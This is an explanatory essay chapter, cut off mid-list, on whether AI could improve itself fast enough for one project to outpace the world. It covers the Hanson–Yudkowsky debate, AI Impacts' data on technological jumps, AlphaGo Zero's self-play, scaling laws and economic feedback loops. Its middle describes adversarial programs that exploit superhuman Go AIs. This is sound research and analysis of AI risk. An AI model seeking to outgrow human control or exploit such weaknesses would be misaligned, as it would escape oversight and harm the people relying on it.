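Science has no owner, so it can't show whether one group could get far ahead of everyone else. To make that question concrete, Hanson invented an imaginary company in 2008, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and enter the market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote in his debate with Yudkowsky that tools often help improve other tools, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate for long.

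The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was by Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out his plan in the 1962 paper *Augmenting Human Intellect*. His aim, reproduced in slides by Nielsen (2015), was to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His team spent years building computer tools that were supposed to help it build better ones. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

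Hanson thought Engelbart's group had everything UberTool would need, though Engelbart never claimed that it might take over the world. The group understood the most powerful invention of the century better than almost anyone else, and its tools reinforced one another unusually closely. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought this was because a working technology needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

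Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools never improved the minds using them. Most of the work of thinking happens in parts of the brain that people can't observe in themselves, and a word processor doesn't change those parts. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing comes from struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 percent becomes 2 percent, and only the share of that gain used to build better tools can contribute to the next round of improvement. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 50 percent faster, but only once, because the faster version is no better at finding further improvements.

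Hanson was incredulous that Yudkowsky put the benefit of computers for office workers at only about 10 percent. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only gains that people could reinvest in better tools. He doubted that computer science would be far behind its current state if nobody had invented the mouse. He wrote that the outcome might have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

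One failed project is too little evidence to choose between these explanations, especially since it ran out of money. But the explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If Yudkowsky is right, a system that can rewrite the algorithms it thinks with would not face the limit that stopped Engelbart. If Hanson is right, such a system would still need thousands of small insights, and it would get most of them from people and other AI systems.

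The history of computing after Engelbart fits Hanson's account better. Engelbart's ideas spread widely, and engineers now design each generation of chips on computers that use the previous generation. This loop has had broad effects and has lasted for decades, but no single firm has been able to keep it to itself.

### Counting sudden advances

Hanson puts the probability of the full catastrophe at much less than one percent, partly because of cases like these. In his Quillette essay, he says that very large sudden advances are rare, as are technologies that broadly improve abilities and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. In the interview with AI Impacts, he adds that most innovation consists of many small steps, and that even a big idea usually needs many small ideas to make it work, which smooths out progress.

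The best data on sudden advances come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts kept expanding until 2020. The group chose 38 technological trends that it thought likely to contain jumps, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of the tallest building. For each new record, it calculated how many years earlier the record came than the previous rate of progress implied. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it was 95 years ahead, because the same rise would have taken 100 years at the previous rate.

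| AI Impacts' finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years that clearly broke from the earlier trend | 12 |
| Events that caused any jump of at least 10 years | 63 |
| Events that caused a clear jump of at least 100 years | 10 |

The ten events in the last row include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Clear jumps of at least a century occurred about once per thousand years in each trend, but they accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. Because the researchers looked for trends with jumps, they treat the frequencies they found as a loose upper bound. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, contained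 a jump of even ten years.

Large sudden advances are therefore rare in any given year, but not rare enough to dismiss. The study measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which can make a moderate improvement look dramatic in a slow-moving field. For example, the first non-stop Atlantic flight was only about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. Nuclear weapons were a much larger advance. They released about 4,500 times as much energy per unit of weight as TNT, while earlier explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective.

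Progress after the jumps also varied. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after a new class of materials produced a jump in 1987, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. By contrast, Egyptian pyramid builders raised the record height for a structure from 62.5 to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

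The growth of ships came closest to the mathematics of a singularity. The size of British warships followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Shipbuilders had evidently reached some limit that the curve didn't show.

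### Base rates and mechanisms

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to using historical frequencies in this way at all. If somebody dropped a 100-megaton bomb on New York, we would predict the effects from what we know about bombs, which outweighs any trend in how long economic transitions usually take. The writer thinks the same holds for superintelligent AI. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating the rates and was appealing only to uncertainty.

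The ballistic missile is a better example than the imaginary bomb because it comes from history. Until 1957 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane, and speeds had been rising gradually. But a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it travels at many times the speed of a plane. As Grace points out, anyone who followed the steady progress of rockets could have predicted that the speed record would jump as soon as rockets had the range to cross the Atlantic. For predicting that jump, knowing how missiles fly was more useful than knowing how often such records jump.

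The forecast would have worked because engineers could calculate the speed that a given range required. In AI, the corresponding quantity is the feedback exponent. Where researchers can measure it, the measurement should carry more weight than the history of bridges and ships. Until they can, the proposed mechanism is a reason to give the base rate less weight, but it isn't enough to derive a probability.

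### Are the three rarities independent?

Multiplying the probabilities of the three features is correct only if the features are independent, or if each probability already takes the others into account. If, for illustration, each feature has a one in ten chance and they are independent, all three occur together in one in a thousand cases. But if a broad method has an even chance of producing sudden gains, and a project with sudden gains has an even chance of keeping its method secret for long enough, the chance of all three is one in forty.

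There are reasons to expect some connection between the breadth of a method and the suddenness of its gains. A reader of the Quillette essay suggested that an ability to improve oneself would lead to fast progress. Sudden gains also make secrecy easier, because a company that needs two months to pull ahead of its rivals has to guard its method for much less time than one that needs ten years.

The historical data give some support to the opposite view, that sudden jumps tend to be narrow. Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, with an average of 4.6 per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Features also jumped more often than measures of overall performance. A builder who cares about one measure can sacrifice others to improve it, as the German army did with the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate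 to hit a target smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons produced an enormous jump in energy per unit of weight but no clear jump in energy per dollar. A method that suddenly made AI better at nearly everything would be unlike most of the jumps on record.

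## Self-play in Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, is much closer to the loop that Good and Chalmers had in mind than Engelbart's tools are. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented it in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program started with random moves, trained on no human games, and became the strongest Go player in the world by repeating a single procedure.

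### How the loop works

The program has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a board position and produces an estimate of who will win and a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess about what to play. The loop runs as follows.

1. Before each move, the search tries out 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At every step of a continuation it follows the move with the highest value of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average result the move has had so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with the moves that the network favours, but results count for more and more as they come in.
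2. The program plays the moves that the search tried most often. They are usually much stronger than the network's first guesses. It plays both sides until the game ends and records the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which finds better moves still.

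The loop works because the search finds better moves than the network does alone. On the Elo rating scale used in chess, the final version of AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185, while its network without search scored only 3,055. Training teaches the network to predict the result of a 1,600-trial search without searching, so the next search starts from a better guess.

AlphaGo Zero improved itself by one method. Each round produced the player that generated the training data for the next, and no human intervened during the run. But the procedure never changed. Getting better at Go didn't help the program design a better search or a better network, or run faster. It played 4.9 million games in its first three-day run, at 25,000 a round, so a round took about 22 minutes on average. Nothing in the design made the rounds shorter as the player got stronger.

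### The results

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo Lee, which learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting player won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

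Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi. It played Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, both champion programs that relied on techniques hand-crafted over decades.

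| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Overtook | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

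The short training times were due in large part to hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 chips, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games from four hours of chess training.

AlphaZero shows that a method can apply more broadly than the systems it produces. The same procedure worked for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random play. A network trained on chess can't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess gave it no head start in shogi or in anything outside board games.

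### Where the curve flattens

AlphaZero's progress was smooth, without the oscillations that earlier research had suggested, but the largest gains came early. In chess, it overtook Stockfish after 300,000 training steps. It trained for another 400,000 and then scored 64 percent in the final match, a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Its lead was larger in shogi, where it overtook Elmo after 110,000 steps and finished about 400 points ahead. These margins are rough because the programs had a minute per move in the matches but only a second in the tests during training.

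Gains in chess flatten partly because the game limits how far any method can improve play. Many experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws at a high level compress the rating scale.

Go is further from that point, and its results give some idea of what more training and a larger network can add. The three-day run took 36 hours, or about 2.5 million games, to get from random play to the level of AlphaGo Lee, which had an Elo rating of 3,739. The 40-day run ended 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, after roughly 12 times as many games on a network twice as deep, or something like 24 times as much computation. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so 1,446 points is an enormous gain, but it took far more computation than getting from random play to AlphaGo Lee's level.

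*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo, a later open-source program that learns in much the same way, was already beating other leading programs after the equivalent of 513 days of computing on one graphics processor. Its developers continued training it past 15,000 such days, and it kept getting stronger. Gains from self-play in Go have therefore continued through at least another tenfold increase in compute, with no clear sign of where they would level off.

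Human researchers also improved the self-play loop by changing the network design and training. When DeepMind trained different networks on the same set of self-play games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added around 600 more. KataGo's changes to the design and training made it several orders of magnitude more efficient than an earlier program, ELF OpenGo. Self-play could not have produced these improvements, because it changes only the weights of a fixed network. A fully recursive system would have to make such discoveries itself.

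### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the result as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to argue that the accumulated knowledge in each field would prevent any AI from advancing quickly in many fields at once. Go had centuries of such knowledge, including expert teachers and many tested tactics, but AlphaGo Zero used none of this and played better. Hanson had also expected capable systems to need many specialised parts from many companies, but a single laboratory built AlphaGo Zero from a simple design.

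The speed also struck Yudkowsky, who wrote that he would have lost money betting against it. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that their developers lost interest in the contest. By his account, this progress didn't even require self-improvement, a term he reserves for a system that improves its own ability to improve. AlphaGo Zero's loop doesn't do that. He conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI.

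Hanson replied that the dispute had always been about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world economy, not about progress in one narrow field. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another. But most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part, so finding one more tool is little evidence that a few of them will ever be enough.

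Hanson is right that AlphaGo Zero doesn't show how many such tools a general AI would need, and a system that has to start again for each board game is far from able to run an economy. But his reply concedes part of the argument. If a simple method can make centuries of expertise unnecessary in one field, expertise alone offers little protection in any other field where the same method works. The number of such fields depends on what self-play requires.

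AlphaGo Zero went further in three days than people had in several centuries, but it played millions of games to do so, at about 19 a second. Silver and colleagues describe human knowledge of Go as the product of millions of games too. Much of AlphaGo Zero's speed came from practising extremely fast, which is impossible where each attempt takes a week in a laboratory or a year in a market.

DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last. The company published its method, and by 2019 outsiders had built similar superhuman programs. One of them, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The design was not hard to copy, but this is little evidence of what would happen if a company kept its method secret.

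### What games supply

Self-play depends on three things that a board game already provides. The first is a perfect simulator. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules, so its search reached only positions that could occur in a real game. A company planning a product launch has no program that correctly predicts what customers and competitors will do next. It could build an approximate simulator, but a search for the best outcome would often find plans that work only because of the simulator's mistakes, and training would then teach those mistakes to the network.

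Games also have a clear winner. A game of Go in AlphaGo Zero's training ended within 722 moves, and a program could score it instantly. Human scoring rules are unclear when players stop before settling who owns each area, so DeepMind used stricter rules designed for computers. The result of a legal strategy or a research programme may take years to arrive, and experts may still disagree about whether it succeeded.

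Finally, a player that faces itself always has an opponent at its own level. A beginner that plays another beginner wins about half its games and can learn from the difference between winning and losing. When Wang and colleagues trained a new network against KataGo, it lost almost every game at first, so they had to start it against early, weak versions of KataGo and raise the difficulty in stages. Most work doesn't come with such stages. A scientist has no ready-made, slightly easier version of an unsolved problem to start with, although researchers have tried to create stages of difficulty by having language models set problems for themselves.

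Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the full state of the game. Few jobs are like this, but some are similar in one respect. Mathematical proofs, for example, can be checked automatically, so self-play may be useful there without being useful everywhere.

### Gaps within a single game

Even in Go, superhuman programs turned out to have surprising weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained attacking programs solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, whether or not that meant playing good Go. The attackers learned only from their own moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its inner workings.

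The first attacker, trained with 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo, won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, while the strict computer scoring still favoured the attacker. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another attacker, which exploited a deeper flaw. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured all of it, while KataGo played as though the stones were safe.

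This second attacker won more than 97 percent of its games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet the attacker played badly enough to lose to amateurs. Training it took less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The same strategy beat other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never faced, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

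So an amateur can beat the attacker, the attacker can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat any professional. An Elo curve can't show this circular pattern because it gives each player a single rating. DeepMind had seen a related problem with AlphaGo Zero. Ratings based only on games between programs of the same family came out unrealistically high, so the team included AlphaGo's matches against humans to anchor the scale. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Actual self-play has produced programs that beat every human in ordinary play but are still far from unexploitable.

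Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the flaw:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions of this kind. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but a retrained one won 56 percent of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.
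- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained a defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against the defender. The final defender beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. A fresh attacker still won 81 percent of games against it at a moderate level of search, with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network uses a design that processes small patches of the board, and the researchers suspected that this made it misjudge long rings. They trained a professional-level program with another design, a vision transformer, but it fell for the same attack.

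The defences did help. Attacks on the repaired programs tended to win less often when the programs searched more deeply, and the arms race increased the resources needed to beat the defender at high levels of search. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. The programs seemed to learn each variation separately, whereas people find them about equally easy to handle, and novices can learn to avoid the danger once somebody explains it.

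With the type of network ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause, though they haven't shown this directly. A program that only plays a copy of itself may have little reason to explore unusual positions. Its opponent misjudges rings in the same way, so the program rarely loses because of the mistake and gets no signal to correct it.

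## Making models larger

Self-play produces a specialist in one game at a time. The language models behind today's chatbots get much of their breadth from a simpler method. Developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then train a larger network on more text. To predict the text of a contract, a proof or a recipe, the network has to learn something about law, mathematics or cooking, so one kind of training improves many abilities at once.

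The method has also lasted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, or roughly tenfold every year and a half. Researchers call this practice scaling, and it is the best real example of a method that is both broad and persistent.

### How error falls with compute

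Researchers measure a language model's prediction error by its loss. This is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right continuation a chance of about one in 20, and a loss of 2 means about one in 7. As compute rises, the loss falls along a power law:

loss = irreducible loss + a × C^(−α)

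Here C is the training compute, and a and α are constants. The irreducible loss is the part that no model could remove, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The rest of the loss shrinks by the same percentage each time compute grows tenfold, so the gains never quite stop, but each takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated α at about 0.05, using a formula without the irreducible term. With that exponent, multiplying compute by k divides the error by k^0.05. To halve the error, developers would need 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

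Later estimates are less discouraging. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and found an exponent of 0.093 for the remaining, reducible loss. Another well-known study, on different data, found 0.154. With exponents in this range, halving the reducible loss takes between about 90 and 1,700 times the compute. But the total loss falls by much less than half. If the irreducible loss is 1.9, for example, a model with a total loss of 3.0 improves only to 2.45.

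Few people care about prediction error for its own sake. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues derive a slope from Epoch's data equivalent to about 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

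### Does the trend still hold?

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the index has followed a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute across many orders of magnitude. If scaling were saturating, the line would bend. But there is little public information about how much compute developers have used since 2024, so the line is least certain for the newest models. The 16-point rise shows that AI systems have kept improving, but developers have also changed their training methods and data, so it's unclear from the rise alone how much of the improvement came from size.

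Developers could run out of training data before they run out of compute. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. If compute keeps growing fourfold or fivefold a year, the amount of text has to grow more than a thousandfold in ten years, and the amount people write isn't growing that fast. Gundlach and colleagues point out that ever larger datasets may force developers to accept worse text.

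Developers can also make better use of the text they have. One team claimed that its filtered dataset made training ten times as efficient, although most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another. Cunningham and colleagues regard filtering as a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about data used after initial training, such as practice tasks, because companies can pay for more of it and AI systems could help produce it. Developers would then depend less on the fixed stock of human writing.

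Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of data would matter. Some argue that most progress in algorithms lets models learn more from the same data, so a shortage need never arise. Others argue that most apparent progress in algorithms actually comes from better data, in which case the supply of such data determines how fast models improve. A limit is plausible, but there is no good public evidence of how close it is, because almost nobody outside the AI companies knows what they spend on data.

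### Who pays for the next step

Scaling isn't self-improvement, because each step needs more chips, electricity and text than the last, and people have to supply them. If those supplies stay fixed, another step is impossible, however capable the current model is.

Making models larger becomes a loop only if AI earns the money for more compute or helps to build it. Cunningham and colleagues model the first possibility. More capable AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more compute and data, which make AI more capable. Output can mean a whole economy's production or one AI company's revenue. They say the effect is self-evidently under way for a single company.

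They ask when such feedback makes growth speed up by itself with no growth in outside inputs, which corresponds to a feedback exponent above 1. (They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.) The condition is:

research loop + training loop + experiment loop > 1

In the research loop, more capable AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable. In the training loop, economic output pays for training compute and data. In the experiment loop, it pays for the compute that human or AI researchers use to look for better algorithms. The two economic loops can therefore raise the sum above 1 even when the research loop alone is below 1.

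If algorithms never improved and developers only made models larger, the strength of the training loop would have to exceed 1 by itself to produce an intelligence explosion. That strength is the percentage by which capability rises when training compute and data both rise by 1 percent, multiplied by the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1 percent. This calculation assumes that spending on compute and data keeps pace with output. Doubling compute and data would have to more than double the output that pays for them. If a company doubled both and its revenue rose by 50 percent, the loop's strength would be about 0.58. The company would keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

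Nobody has measured this properly, but we can make a crude check from the available figures. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold. If we ignore data and assume that the extra compute explains all of the revenue growth, revenue rises by about 0.7 percent for each one percent increase in compute, which is below the threshold. The true figure could be lower, because better algorithms and wider adoption also brought in revenue, or higher, because revenue lags behind capability. Investors have so far covered most of the companies' spending, as one would expect if the loop didn't yet pay for itself.

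A single company can grow faster than average for a time, and Cunningham and colleagues mention Anthropic as an outlier. Part of such growth may come from taking customers from rivals, which adds nothing to the growth of AI as a whole. The loop is still hard to see in the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

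The loop is also slow, because companies must build factories, power plants and data centres to turn the money into compute. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI systems might one day shorten these delays by designing chips or running the factories, but until then this loop would produce a rise over years.

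### Algorithms that need scale

Better algorithms seem to offer an alternative to more compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If researchers could achieve that on a fixed set of chips, they would hardly need to scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions the gain came from. They trained small models, removed one modern feature at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed at this scale by a factor of 7.9. These changes included replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Multiplying the separate effects would have given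 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

The researchers then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage, and a better balance between model size and data adds another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

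The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, even without further inventions, because its loss falls along a steeper power law. By the paper's figures, each tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.2 times larger. Some of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions therefore came from one invention in 2017, which became more valuable as compute budgets grew.

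The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the results for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond any model the team trained. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, which may exaggerate the gap. Ho and colleagues, who fitted equations to published models, had judged changes in the exponents to be negligible. But compute and algorithms improved together in the published record, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Experiments that change one thing at a time can separate them better, even if they are small.

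Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 58-fold and 9,500-fold. Using the frontier rate to forecast progress for a project with fixed compute could therefore give a figure that is far too high, because the frontier gains may have depended on getting more chips.

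Such a project could still exceed the lower rate. If it already had a great deal of compute, a new design as good as the transformer would bring a large gain at once. That gain would not keep growing by itself, so the project would soon need another such design. It might also have trouble recognising one. Gundlach and colleagues expect some improvements to look modest, or even harmful, until somebody tries them at large scale.

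An extreme model in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues shows how progress could stop. In the model, capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but any quality beyond the amount of compute has no effect. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. Raising quality further, even to a million, adds nothing, so an AI researcher could keep discovering better algorithms without being able to use them.

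The same authors also give a reason to doubt that past progress is a good guide. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. If AI systems had to improve themselves on a fixed number of chips, they would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has put nearly as many resources into this as companies have put into scaling, so past progress doesn't show how far such methods could go.

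In these results, the speed of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that activate only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. A forecaster who compared them with LSTMs could therefore report exponential progress in algorithms for years, even if nobody found a better algorithm in that time.

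### Thorstad's case from diminishing returns

Thorstad thinks problems of this kind will prevent anyone from making AI many orders of magnitude more intelligent. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chip researchers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only through enormous increases in staff and money, because their productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

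He adds that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of an algorithm's work arbitrarily fast but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Physical limits, such as the size of atoms, may prevent other improvements.

Discoveries will probably get harder, as most models of an intelligence explosion already assume. But the example of chips is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. With transistor counts doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over that period, so research became only about 1.6 times harder with each tenfold improvement. As with Chollet's figures for physics, this added difficulty has to be weighed against the research labour that the improvements provide. Chips don't do research, but if research labour had grown in step with them, each tenfold improvement would have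 supplied ten times the labour for a problem 1.6 times as hard.

Thorstad's other main piece of evidence concerns what computing achieves. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected decades of records from five fields and compared performance with the computing power used.

| Problem | Gain with ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power explains |
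|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Weather three days ahead | Error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Offshore oil drilling at BP | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

*The protein result rests on five systems. The oil result allows for the fact that wells became harder to find over time.*

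In each field, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains. America's national weather agency increased its computing power nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Thorstad concludes that if intelligence behaves the same way, hardware would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

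### What a logarithmic scale changes

For chess and Go, the conclusion depends on the unit used to measure progress. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the reply to Princeton CITP's chess example applies here too. By the Elo formula, given in University at Buffalo notes, a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against its old self by about four. Thompson and colleagues report that chess programs improved by an average of 37.6 points a year, which means their odds grew by a steady 24 percent a year.

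Language models raise the same difficulty. A small-looking fall in loss, from 3.0 to 2.45, multiplies the probability that the model gives to an actual 100-token passage by about 10^24. Epoch's index has risen in almost a straight line, while the "time horizon" of the research group METR, an estimate of how long a task AI can handle, has risen exponentially. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If the time horizon measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined.

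*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that the logarithmic scale is the natural one because benchmark scores plotted against the logarithm of compute trace curves of about the same width, and because this scale corresponds best to IQ. These are good reasons to use the scale for graphs, but they don't show how much more a system can do in the world when it moves up by one unit.

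So Thorstad can't show that progress in games is slow just by pointing to Elo ratings. He challenges defenders to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning are such a measure. But he also asks why growth on that measure should bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design AI, and better odds at chess don't show that it would. The reply also doesn't help with weather forecasting, where degrees are already a natural unit and errors were still 3 degrees after a trillion-fold increase in computing power.

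Changing the units used to measure progress also doesn't change the resources each step requires. Even when measured in odds of winning, the strength of chess programs grew less than proportionally, as roughly the 0.6 power of computing power. Their steady exponential progress depended on hardware that other people kept improving.

Whether AI could pay for that growth itself doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, because the loop begins and ends with compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that the units of capability cancel out of their condition for the research loop, and the same is true of the training loop. In chess, doubling the computing power adds about 73 Elo points, which is equivalent to raising the odds of winning by 52 percent. If an AI company doubled its compute and data and earned 50 percent more, its growth would slow whether it described the improvement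 in Elo points or in odds.

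## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Scaling depends on a stock of human writing that grows slowly. Reinforcement learning lets a language model generate much of its own training material. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, such as equations with known solutions or code that has to pass tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's loop, with a marking program in place of the rules of Go. But developers apply it after training the model on text, so the model starts from what it has learned from human writing rather than from random moves.

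### How the loop works

In a common version, each step runs as follows.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 16, each with its reasoning.
2. A program gives each answer 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Training compares each mark with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
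4. Training adjusts the network to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

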